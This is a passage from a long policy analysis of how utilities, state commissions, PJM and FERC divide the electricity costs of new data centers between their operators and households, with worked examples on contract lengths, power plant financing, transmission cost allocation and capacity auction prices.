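PacifiCorp, another Oregon utility, took the law's other option, individual agreements. In November, the commission approved a framework that uses these agreements to charge each new data center for its own costs. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (2026) explains that this approach suits PacifiCorp's rural, spread-out territory. It should work well for a line that serves one site, but the utility and the commission will still have to argue about a data center's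 share of the costs for a plant or line that many customers use.

### When the contract ends before the debt does

Few of the new contracts last the decades a utility needs to recover the cost of a substation or power plant. The table shows how much would remain unpaid on a $100 million substation that a utility pays off in equal amounts over 40 years if its only customer left when the contract ended.

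| Length of contract | Paid off | Still unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years (Oregon's minimum) | $25 million | $75 million |
| 14 years (Virginia) | $35 million | $65 million |
| 20 years (Florida Power and Light) | $50 million | $50 million |

The exit fee does not help here, because the customer has met its obligations. In Virginia, both the fee and the collateral shrink to zero over the 14 years. The other customers would have to pay the $65 million, plus the utility's profit on the unpaid balance, unless the utility found a new use for the substation.

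Defenders of the tariffs have three decent replies. The first is that most customers will probably stay. A company that has filled a building with servers and secured 100 MW of scarce power has little reason to abandon it when its contract ends, and in Virginia it would keep paying the minimum charges. This argument is less convincing for leased data centers, since tenants can leave more easily than owners.

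Another customer can also take over the equipment. A vacant 100 MW connection is valuable in a region where developers wait years for power, and Virginia's terms let customers transfer capacity they no longer need. But if one data center leaves because demand for computing has collapsed, others will probably leave at the same time, with nobody to take over their substations when households most need that protection.

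The remaining argument against stricter terms is that they could drive away customers that would have lowered everyone's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also describes this benefit. A 40-year contract would close the gap in the table, but few developers would sign one. Households would lose out only where the utility had spare capacity to serve those developers cheaply.

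Commissions can avoid much of this problem by collecting the money at the start. PGE's flat distribution charge covers the full cost of expanding the local system, and its rules let large customers pay up front for local equipment they do not share, such as a substation, so that no debt remains on it.

Large data centers connect to high-voltage transmission lines and rarely affect the cost of local distribution, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises regulators. It recommends focusing on transmission and generation, which make up most of what households pay in most places. These costs are also the hardest to assign to one customer, and Virginia's rule guarantees only 60% of the generation charge.

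## Build, bring or buy: who pays for new power plants

The pledge's first commitment covers generation, the cost that Virginia's tariff guarantees least. Companies promise to pay in full for the power they need, from plants that are new or "otherwise additive." The White House text doesn't specify who must own the plants or who decides whether they are additive.

### What makes supply additive

If additive supply means power the grid would not otherwise have had, an existing plant doesn't qualify. Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of power plants and peak demand of 9,500 MW, and a new data center adds 500 MW to that peak.

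| What the data center buys | Power plants in the region | Peak demand | Spare capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (before it opens) | 10,000 MW | 9,500 MW | 500 MW |
| The output of an existing 500 MW plant | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW | none |
| The output of a new 500 MW plant | 10,500 MW | 10,000 MW | 500 MW |

A company that buys from the existing plant has a contract for every megawatt it uses, and may pay a high price. But the homes and businesses that relied on that plant now have only the other 9,500 MW, and the region has no spare capacity if a plant breaks down.

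Technology companies have made several kinds of power deals. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* mentions Amazon's plan for a data center next to Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, which was already running. Microsoft agreed to buy power from the former Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is restarting. This adds supply if the owner would otherwise have left the plant closed. Google has planned data centers alongside new generation. These deals came before the pledge, so they don't show whether the companies are keeping it.

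Other cases are harder to classify. A contract that keeps an old plant open adds power only if the plant would otherwise have closed, and the owner has a strong incentive to claim that it would have. Even a new plant may add little if its builder takes turbines that another utility would have used. Gas turbines are in short supply, and new plants can take up to five years to build, according to Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*.

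The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the restriction. Its paper *State utility laws are the primary barrier* argues that electricity law normally lets any customer contract with new or existing supply, and calls the companies' promise an "overcompromise" made to keep public support. The institute has a point about fairness, since nobody asks a new steel mill to bring its own power plant. But the restriction also preserves the 500 MW of spare capacity in the table.

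### Three ways to supply a data center

A company can put a power plant at the data center, contract with an independent plant elsewhere and have the grid deliver the power, or have its utility build a plant and bill the company for the cost. Households face very different risks under each arrangement.

| Supply route | Who pays for construction overruns | Who pays for fuel | Who pays after the contract ends |
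| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant on the data center's site | The plant's owner or the data center company | The plant's owner or the data center company | The plant's owner |
| Contract with an independent plant | The plant's owner, unless the contract passes overruns to the buyer | Whichever side the contract names | The plant's owner, who has to find another buyer |
| Plant built by the utility | The data center company, if its payments follow actual costs; otherwise all customers | All customers, usually in proportion to their use | The utility's other customers |

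Suppose a utility budgets $1 billion for a plant, spends $1.2 billion, and recovers the money in equal amounts over 30 years. The data center leaves when its 15-year contract ends. If its payments were based on the original budget, it has paid $500 million and the other customers owe the remaining $700 million. If its payments were based on the actual cost, the other customers still owe $600 million. On the other two routes, the plant's owner or the data center company would bear those losses.

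Fuel costs are harder to separate. Utilities pass higher gas prices on to customers through a "fuel adjustment" on the bill (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026). The group, which advocates against new gas plants, reports that higher fuel costs in 2025 made Louisiana bills 8 to 29% higher than a year earlier, depending on the utility. A data center pays for the fuel used to generate its power, but if its plants push up the price of gas, other customers pay more too. This is true even of a gas plant on the data center's site, because its fuel comes from the same market.

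Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Inside Climate News that data centers with on-site power plants generally still need a deal for grid power, particularly for when those plants aren't working.

### Why state law decides which routes are open

Many states give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in its territory. A data center there generally cannot buy directly from an independent plant, so its utility has to build a plant or buy the power for it. Retail choice laws let customers pick their own supplier in places such as Ohio and most of Texas. Nebraska created a narrower exception this year with LB 1261, which lets a private company build a plant for a single very large customer.

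R Street calls the monopoly laws the "prime barrier" to the first commitment. It names ten monopoly states where businesses want retail competition: Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Michigan, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and Wisconsin. The governors of all but Michigan, Virginia and Wisconsin signed the pledge. A governor who promised to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible" could start by asking the legislature to change these laws. The laws do have exceptions, and some large customers in Virginia already buy power from companies other than Dominion.

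R Street's best argument is that data centers can raise a utility's borrowing costs even under a large-load tariff. The parent company still bears the risk of a failed deal, whether the utility serves data centers under a strict tariff or through a separate company. Lenders may therefore charge the parent more, and its other customers pay the difference. If a utility has $10 billion in debt and a lower credit rating eventually raises its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, it would pay an extra $25 million a year in interest that wouldn't appear on any data center's bill.

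Utility executives know about this risk. Drew Marsh, chief executive of Entergy, which has utilities in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, told S&P Global (2024) that one nuclear plant for data centers "could be bigger than the entire balance sheet of the existing company," meaning the local utility that would build it.

Under retail choice, the data center and its supplier would bear the cost of an abandoned plant. Households still wouldn't be protected from scarce supply, because a data center free to choose its supplier can contract with an existing plant. R Street wants companies to have that freedom, but the pledge asks them to give it up. Ohio's households have retail choice but are still exposed to the regional prices that data centers push up.

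Utilities argue that they can serve everyone better by planning the system as a whole. Entergy Louisiana's *Meta's move to Louisiana* says the plants and lines it is building for Meta will make service more reliable and keep rates low for all its customers. A utility can also move quickly. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that the need for speed led Entergy to build Meta's first plants itself. If a plant turns out to be bigger than the data center needs, the utility can use the extra capacity to serve other customers.

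But utilities also have a financial interest in this arrangement. They earn their profits by building infrastructure and charging customers for it, as Energy Connects' *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* explains. A plant that a data center builds for itself earns them nothing. Peskoe said utilities dislike self-supply for a similar reason, and that they don't charge data centers the full cost of grid upgrades because they want to attract them. He suggested letting data centers seek competitive deals outside the utility. A utility's interest in building is a good reason for a commission to ask for competing bids, though it doesn't make the utility's plan a bad one.

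The utilities that signed the pledge have not agreed on whether customers can buy their own power on the market. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance told NOTUS that utilities "take a few different positions" on the question, and that this part of the pledge had been harder to work out than large-load tariffs. A utility can sign the pledge and still oppose retail choice, because a company can meet the first commitment by paying for a plant that its utility builds.

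### Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas

On July 23 the White House said Crusoe's own gas plant and batteries were supplying all the power for its new 900 MW campus in Abilene. This was the only one of the White House's seven examples that did not depend on a utility.

The campus was not yet running. Crusoe (2026) had announced it in late March as a site for Microsoft. Land clearing was under way at the time, and Crusoe expected to switch on the first building in mid-2027, according to tED Magazine's *Microsoft to Build Dedicated AI Factory Campus in Texas*.

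The claim is more accurate as a description of the plan. Converge Digest describes a 900 MW plant with batteries on the customer's side of the utility meter, and two buildings with up to 336 MW of computing equipment each. That equipment would need at most 672 MW, leaving 228 MW for cooling and other uses, so the plant should be big enough on a normal day. It is less certain that the plant could power the whole campus with a large turbine out of service, because batteries usually last for hours and repairs can take weeks.

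In its announcement, Crusoe says the plant is there "to support grid resilience," which suggests that the campus will have a grid connection. If so, the price of backup service matters to other customers. At the invented delivery price used for Virginia, $8 per kilowatt per month, reserving 900 MW all year would cost $86.4 million. If the campus needed the grid in only one month and paid only for that month, it would pay $7.2 million, and other customers might have to cover the remaining $79.2 million. A minimum demand charge would prevent most of that shortfall.

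The older Crusoe campus next door, which serves OpenAI and Oracle, relies mainly on the regional grid. Fortune (2026) reported that it also has a 350 MW gas plant, which Oracle has described as backup. Crusoe expects the two campuses to have a combined capacity of about 2,100 MW, so more than half would be at the campus that uses the grid. The White House claim covers only the new campus, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Crusoe's Abilene data centers don't use the grid.

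If Crusoe builds the new campus as planned, it will still be a good example of the first commitment. The power supply is new, and Texas households will owe nothing for the plant if it goes over budget or Microsoft leaves.

### Entergy and Meta in Richland Parish, Louisiana

Louisiana is one of the monopoly states on R Street's list, and Meta is getting its power there from plants that the utility, Entergy, builds. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three gas plants of 754 MW each for Meta's Hyperion data center. S&P Global reported that environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected. In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced an agreement for seven more gas plants.

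The ten plants together could supply 7,540 MW, six times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026), a critical commentary by an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Marsh estimated in 2024 that a 1,000 MW customer would use 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, while Entergy's retail customers in all four states used about 120 terawatt-hours. At that rate, the 5,000 MW of computing that Meta plans would use about a third as much electricity as all those customers did.

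The commission has not yet decided on the seven additional plants. It voted 4–1 to fast-track the case and let Entergy skip an official recommendation from the commission's judge, according to *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech* by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that opposes the plants. In August, it voted 3–1 to reject subpoenas that a judge had recommended for information on jobs and power demand (McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The commission scheduled its decision for December 16, 2026. Two weeks before that date, opponents asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

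#### Who pays for the ten plants

Data Center Dynamics reported that Meta agreed to pay "the full annual revenue" for the first three plants for 15 years, which presumably means their yearly revenue requirement. A Meta executive said the company had worked with Entergy so that the utility's "other consumers aren’t paying our costs," as quoted in Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). If Meta's payments are based on the plants' actual cost, the payments will include any overruns during those years.

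At least one of the plants is already over its original budget, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*. Estimates for the whole project have also grown. In March, Fortune (2026) put the cost of all ten plants at nearly $11 billion. By August, S&P Global was reporting $12.9 billion for 5,200 MW of new gas generation, about the combined capacity of the last seven plants alone. The two figures may not cover the same work, but the difference is large.

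Outsiders can't check who would pay for an overrun, because Entergy has kept some of the cost terms confidential, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know*.

The years after the contract are a bigger risk. Fortune reports a 15-year contract. Commissioner Davante Lewis, who opposed the first deal, said the agreements for all ten plants commit Meta to 15 to 20 years of payments (Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026)). If Entergy recovered $11 billion in equal amounts over 30 years, $5.5 billion would be unpaid after 15 years and about $3.7 billion after 20.

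Entergy argues that Louisiana will need the plants in the 2040s even if Meta leaves. If so, other customers would get working plants at about half their original cost, which could be a bargain. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout*, by IEEFA, a research institute critical of gas investment, considers the opposite case, in which AI demand falls short and ratepayers are liable for plants they don't need. Entergy's argument is fairly convincing for the three approved plants. Ordinary growth seems much less likely to absorb all ten if Meta left, especially if other data centers were closing at the same time.

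Martucci (2026) reported in November, in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales*, that Entergy had also signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to run ten new plants in Louisiana. At the time, the commission had approved only three for Meta. A firm contract reserves space in a pipeline, usually for a fee that the buyer owes whether or not the gas flows. If Meta left and the plants stood idle, someone would still have to pay that fee.

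Entergy's contract for the first three plants is with Laidley, a Meta subsidiary. Meta has sold 80% of the data center to Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The commission declined to investigate the sale, according to *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the project. As with a leased data center, households' protection depends on who guarantees Laidley's payments.

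#### The savings Entergy claims

Entergy promises its customers savings beyond the full payment of connection costs that the White House cited. Marsh said Meta's contributions to maintaining and upgrading the grid would save households and small businesses more than $2.65 billion over two decades, Utility Dive reported.

That comes to about $132 million a year, or $11 a month for each customer if a million of them share it equally. That saving is plausible because a customer as large as Meta can cover many of the fixed costs that others now pay. But Entergy has not released the calculation, according to Straight Arrow News. The total also covers 20 years, so if Meta's agreements last only 15, Meta could leave five years before the period ends.

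#### The dispute over the Cottonwood plant

Entergy wanted to buy Cottonwood, a 1,260 MW gas plant in Texas that is more than 20 years old. *Gov. Landry weighs in on Entergy’s proposed power plant purchase* (Muller, 2026) reported that Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, concluded in June that the purchase would add $8 to $13 a month to the average customer's bill. That increase would cancel most or all of an $11 saving.

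Atlas Holdings bought the Cottonwood plant in 2024 in a package of 14 facilities that cost $600 million. Entergy tentatively agreed to pay $1.4 billion for Cottonwood alone, and Sisung put the full cost at $1.8 billion, including repairs. Atlas had made an unsolicited offer, so there was no competitive bidding. Sisung called the price a "scarcity premium" and attributed it to Meta's demand.

At $1.8 billion, Cottonwood would cost about $1,430 per kilowatt. The ten new plants would cost about $1,460 per kilowatt by the March estimate and roughly $2,400 by the August estimate. Entergy's chief financial officer told Utility Dive that the old plant was "quite competitive" with building a new one. The August estimate supports Entergy's point about value, but it equally supports Sisung's point about scarcity.

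The two sides disagreed most about why Entergy needed the plant. Sisung wrote that the shortfall was "predominantly attributable" to Meta. Entergy and Meta denied this and said the plant was for general growth in demand. Phillip May, who runs Entergy Louisiana, said the need was "well-established long before Meta expressed interest in Louisiana," and Marsh pointed to steel mills, petrochemical plants and natural gas export terminals.

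Both explanations can fit the same shortage. Suppose Entergy has 1,000 MW to spare, new factories need 700 MW, and Meta needs 900 MW before its own plants open. Entergy would be 600 MW short, though it could serve either the factories or Meta alone. The commission would need a forecast without Meta to settle the argument. If that forecast still showed a shortage, May would be right about at least part of the need.

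Straight Arrow News reported that testimony in the case attributed the near-term need mainly to the "timing and magnitude" of Meta's demand. The first commitment does not cover timing, so a company can pay in full for new plants and still leave its utility short of power for several years if its data center opens before the plants do.

Buying Cottonwood would not have added new power, no matter who paid for it. The plant was already running and connected to Louisiana's grid, so the purchase would have given Entergy's customers first claim on its output and left less for everyone else in the region.

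Governor Landry said Entergy had promised him that it would not pass on the costs of serving Meta to ratepayers, and he urged the commission not to let anyone "take advantage of power markets" at ratepayers' expense. Entergy dropped the purchase before the commission ruled. The company said it would look for ways to reduce the initial effect on bills and intended to try again, so the commission may still have to decide who pays for Cottonwood.

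## Grid upgrades and wholesale prices

The pledge's second commitment covers power lines. It is easy to apply to a line that serves only the data center, but much harder for one that a whole region uses. Regional power prices are even harder to address, and none of the five commitments mentions them.

### Who should pay for a shared line

Regulators have two main ways to assign the cost of a network upgrade, such as a bigger high-voltage line that a whole county uses. Under "but for" charging, the newcomer pays for whatever the utility would not have built if the newcomer had not come. Under the other method, everyone who benefits shares the cost, roughly in proportion to their benefit.

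Under "but for" charging, what a data center pays can depend on when it connects, even though the method sounds like what the companies promised. Suppose a line has room for another 300 MW, and three data centers of 300 MW each connect to it, a year apart. The first uses the existing room and pays nothing. The second needs a $200 million upgrade, which adds room for 1,000 MW because lines come in large sizes. It pays the full amount, and the third uses some of the leftover room for free. If the three shared the cost equally, each would pay about $67 million. If the upgrade also made blackouts less likely in a nearby town, the town would owe a share too, and someone would have to estimate how much.

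The R Street Institute argues that the pledge's promise on grid upgrades is fair but complicated to carry out. One line can benefit thousands or millions of customers, and regulators gave up "but for" charging for large projects two decades ago. Working out each customer's exact benefit is impractical or even impossible, so FERC adopted a looser standard, upheld by the courts, that requires what customers pay to be "roughly commensurate" with their benefits. Regional rules also assign the costs to utilities, not data centers, so a state commission has to divide them again. R Street would limit direct charging to cases where data centers are the main beneficiaries, such as local upgrades they buy from competing transmission companies.

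Consumer advocates reply that existing rules charge households for lines that data centers made necessary. Maryland's Office of People’s Counsel, in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order* (2026), said PJM's current rules "guarantee that residential customers will bear" these costs. Other states' consumer advocates joined its filing. Buckeye, a wholesale power cooperative, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of growth in Dominion's part of PJM, largely from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across the region.

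R Street is right that nobody can calculate exact shares of a large line, but a rough standard can still assign most of the cost to data centers when they are the main reason for building it. R Street itself acknowledges that a refined version of the standard might satisfy the spirit of the pledge. The second division, which turns a utility's share into charges on customers, is the harder problem.

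### How PJM divides the cost now

Under PJM's existing "but for" rule, a customer that asks for new transmission service pays the full cost of the minimum upgrades its request makes necessary. Data centers usually don't make such a request, because their local utility adds them to the demand it already serves. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the utility then plans the local upgrades itself, and all the transmission customers in its zone, the area its wires cover, share the cost. PJM checks only that these projects do no harm to the wider grid.

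R Street says that such projects make up more than 90% of transmission projects and that utilities propose them with little oversight and no competition. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel has a complaint before FERC about the projects' growing cost, according to the trade publication RTO Insider.

PJM divides the cost of major regional lines differently. It charges half to all zones according to their share of peak demand, and the other half according to a model of how much each zone uses the line.

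Suppose a regional line for the 500 MW data center costs $60 million a year. The data center's zone has 5,500 MW of the region's 150,000 MW of demand, so it pays $1.1 million of the half that is divided by demand. The model assigns the zone 80% of the other half, or $24 million, which brings the zone's total to $25.1 million. If everyone in the zone pays the same price per megawatt, the data center pays only $2.3 million of that total.

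The state commission could assign the zone's entire $25.1 million to the data center. Customers in other zones would still owe the remaining $34.9 million, and many of them live in states whose commissions have no authority over that data center.

### FERC's June orders

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change its rules for large customers. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out that the orders did not change any rules themselves. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's existing tariff appeared to be unjust and unreasonable, partly because it didn't do enough to prevent cost shifts.

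One of FERC's two proposed remedies for shared lines would have PJM and its utilities publish, in one searchable place, the upgrades that large customers need and the estimated cost of each. State regulators had asked for this. The chair of Iowa's utility regulator said at a meeting with FERC that "if we, at the state level, can't see the driver," the state can't assign the cost to whoever caused it.

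The second remedy is a cost recovery agreement. The utility or other supplier that arranges transmission for a data center would have to post collateral, and would owe a minimum contribution if the data center used less than planned or never opened. This would fill a gap in state tariffs. A data center's minimum payment under those tariffs goes to its own utility, which may not credit the money to a neighboring cooperative that uses the same transmission lines.

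A hypothetical example shows how far the agreement would go. A zone's transmission system costs $400 million a year and serves 5,000 MW. The utility spends another $100 million a year on upgrades for a 500 MW data center. All customers pay the same price per megawatt, and the data center's minimum contribution equals the ordinary charge for 500 MW.

| What happens | Data center's supplier pays | Other customers pay |
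| --- | --- | --- |
| The data center opens as planned | $45 million | $455 million |
| It never opens, and there is no agreement | nothing | $500 million |
| It never opens, but there is an agreement | $45 million | $455 million |

Under the agreement, a customer that doesn't arrive must pay what it would have paid if it had, which saves the other customers $45 million. They still pay $55 million more than before the upgrade, because the ordinary price spreads the upgrade's cost over everyone. FERC wrote that it did not intend to question the existing regional methods for dividing costs. The Office of People's Counsel objects to those methods, and these figures support its objection. A larger minimum payment could cover more of the cost, and FERC invited other methods of setting the minimum.

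FERC left retail cost shifts to the states. It was "encouraged by" the pledge, but did not rely on it as a safeguard.

The grid operators submitted their first reports on July 20. Climate Solutions Law (2026), a legal blog, describes them as plans for keeping power reliable as large customers connect. PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) gave the status of proposals PJM was still discussing with its members. Full replies to the orders were due on August 17, but operators could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare their own proposals, according to NASUCA (2026), the national association of state consumer advocates.

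The orders also leave out much of the country. White & Case, a law firm, notes that they apply only to regional grid operators, while a separate FERC rulemaking remains open for other areas. Those areas include Georgia, where Georgia Power runs its own system. Most of Texas has a grid operator, but its grid is largely outside FERC's control.

### Texas charges for connections up front

Texas first addressed how large customers connect to the grid. Senate Bill 6 requires new customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. They must also make a financial commitment and contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them. Lawmakers rejected separate tariffs for data centers.

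This approach works best for equipment that serves one site, because a data center that pays for its substation upfront leaves no debt behind. The study fee and disclosure rule also discourage developers from asking several utilities for the same power.

The cost of shared lines is harder to assign. Texas has divided most of it according to demand in four 15-minute periods a year, the peaks of June, July, August and September. A data center that predicts those periods can avoid much of the charge. At a hypothetical price of $60 a year per kilowatt, a data center that uses 500 MW in all four periods owes $30 million. If it runs its backup generators and takes only 100 MW from the grid in those periods, it owes $6 million, and other customers pay the remaining $24 million.

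Rewarding customers that cut their demand at the peak makes sense because the grid then needs fewer lines. But a data center that does this still uses the lines at full power for nearly all the other hours of the year. Senate Bill 6 told the state commission to review this method, and Governor Abbott's promise that data centers will help lower household bills depends heavily on what replaces it. Without separate tariffs, Texas has to lower those bills through the rules for shared costs.

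### One price for everyone's capacity

In a capacity market, power plant owners get paid for promising that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM estimates the region's peak demand and adds a reserve. Owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. It then pays every accepted plant the same price per megawatt-day, even if the owner offered to take less. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains that the marginal offer, the last one PJM needs, sets that price. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay according to their customers' demand at the peak and pass the cost on.

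Suppose other customers need 123,500 MW, and PJM can buy that capacity at $200 per megawatt-day. Data centers then add 6,500 MW, which brings the total to 130,000 MW. PJM has to accept more expensive offers to get enough capacity, and the price rises to $300.

| | Price per MW-day | Other customers pay per year | Data centers pay per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the data centers | $200 | $9.02 billion | nothing |
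| With the data centers | $300 | $13.52 billion | $0.71 billion |

The $100 increase costs about $4.7 billion a year across the 130,000 MW. Data centers make up 5% of demand, so they pay about $237 million of that. Other customers pay the remaining $4.5 billion for the same amount of capacity they needed before, and most of that money goes to power plants that already existed.

Even if every data center in this example had paid for its substation and honored its large-load tariff, the auction price would have been the same. The first commitment might have changed it, because 6,500 MW of new plants would have kept the price at $200 if they had been ready in time and had offered capacity at $200 or less.

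An increase of $100 per megawatt-day in the auction price costs a household about $110 a year if it uses 3 kilowatts at the peak and its supplier buys all its capacity at that price.

Texas doesn't have a capacity market like this one. When power is scarce there, prices rise in the hourly market instead, and suppliers pass on the increase too.

### What PJM's auctions have cost

PJM's capacity price was more than 11 times as high in the latest auction as it was four auctions earlier, according to prices listed in the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026).

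| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Under a price cap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | Yes |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | Yes |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | Yes |

For the household in the last example, the increase from the first price to the last is about $27 a month. Households whose utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts pay less of this increase.

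The last auction, in July 2026, cleared at the cap and came to $16.4 billion. PJM (2026) reported that the region was still 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. PJM would therefore have less in reserve if plants broke down in 2028, though this doesn't mean there will be blackouts. Only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought came from new plants or upgrades to existing ones. High prices should attract builders, but the New Jersey investigation found that uncertainty about data center growth and about PJM's own plans to change the market deterred investors.

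PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centers by comparing actual auction costs with what the auctions would have cost without data center demand. Its president, Joe Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges over the last four auctions.

Much of this cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones that had not been built but could open by the delivery year. Households can therefore pay higher prices because of forecast data centers that never open.

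In the fall, utilities in the region lowered their demand forecasts for large customers, and analysts at Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW of extra capacity instead of the roughly 6,800 MW it had first planned to buy. Howland (2026) reported the estimate on November 3 in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The July auction had already set the price for 2028/29 using the older, higher forecasts.

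*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) blames high prices less on data centers than on how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, rebuilt PJM's main planning model and estimates that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells access to its own version, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is also compatible with the monitor's, since data centers can add demand while a flawed model makes PJM pay too much for each additional megawatt. If the firm is right, PJM could lower household bills without collecting more from data centers.

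### The January agreement

In their agreement of January 16, 2026, the White House and the 13 PJM governors asked PJM to do six things:

1. Hold a special "backstop" auction by September 2026 that would offer new power plants a guaranteed price for 15 years.
2. Charge the cost to suppliers serving new data centers, unless they had secured their own new capacity or agreed to cut their use when power was scarce.
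3. Keep the price cap for the next two regular auctions.
4. Improve its forecasts of demand from large customers.
5. Speed up its studies of power plants waiting to connect.
6. Start work on reforming the capacity market.

The price cap was the easiest measure to deliver. FERC approved it on April 28 for the 2028/29 and 2029/30 delivery years, along with a minimum price to protect investors. PJM scheduled the 2029/30 auction for December. The cap limits what households pay, but it doesn't change how PJM divides costs between households and data centers, and it can make building power plants less attractive. In June, FERC also approved a faster connection process for up to ten state-sponsored power projects.

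#### The backstop auction

The backstop auction matters most for the pledge because it would charge the cost of new plants to the customers that made them necessary. PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026), FERC wanted more work on how to divide the cost, what utilities owe if they leave PJM, and how much collateral suppliers must post. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, criticized the "mess" at PJM (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026).

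PJM filed an amended version of its reliability backstop proposal on October 29. PJM would open the auction on March 1, 2027, and publish the results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). It would divide the cost according to the growth in large customers' demand between summer 2026 and the 2028/29 delivery year. It would count only growth that local utilities report as firm, which should keep out some speculative projects.

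PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day for backstop capacity. At that price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW about $128 million. The regular auction cost $16.4 billion. Even if data centers paid for the whole backstop, other customers would pay most of the regular auction's cost, at a price that data centers helped push up. New plants could lower that price later, but 630 MW is less than half a percent of what the region buys.

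PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity in each zone rather than billing data centers directly. A supplier that serves both data centers and households could spread the charge among all of them. When PJM first filed the plan, it acknowledged that the plan's success depended on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

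#### The rule on bringing new power

Another PJM plan would have come close to making the pledge's first commitment a rule by requiring large customers without matching new generation to cut their use first when power ran short. On October 9 FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large customer and a registry to track them, but rejected the rest. It said the plan for cutting off large customers intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

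The market monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large customers it didn't have enough power to serve. FERC denied it too, although Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro had agreed with the monitor that PJM lacked ways to control growth in demand. For now, a data center in PJM can sign the pledge, connect without bringing new power, and pay the same capacity price as everyone else.

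### What Ohio and West Virginia can do alone

The governors of Ohio and West Virginia both signed the pledge, but their households are exposed to PJM's prices in different ways.

Ohio's utilities generally buy power for households instead of generating it themselves. The state commission's August order gives data centers on AEP Ohio's default service their own auctions, but the companies that bid to supply households still have to pay for PJM capacity, and they include that cost in their bids. If data centers in Virginia push up the regional capacity price, the increase is passed on to households in Columbus through those bids.

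West Virginia's main utilities still own power plants, which gives households there some protection from rising capacity prices. A utility that needs 1,000 MW of capacity and owns 800 MW has to buy only 200 MW. If the price rises by $100 per megawatt-day, it pays an extra $7.3 million a year, instead of the $36.5 million it would pay if it bought all 1,000 MW. A utility with more capacity than it needs can sell the extra at the higher price, and its customers gain if the state commission passes the money on to them.

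That protection has limits. If new data centers in West Virginia use up the utility's spare capacity, the utility has to buy more power at the regional price or build another plant. Its customers also pay a share of half the cost of every major regional transmission line in PJM, including lines built mainly for data centers in other states.

If either governor's state banned data centers, those in neighboring states would still raise the regional price. A state could press its utilities to leave PJM, but they would need another way to secure power and run the grid. Under the amended backstop plan, a supplier that left would also still owe its share of the charges until the end of the term. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that no state can fully protect itself from the higher market costs that data centers cause, so PJM and FERC have to act.

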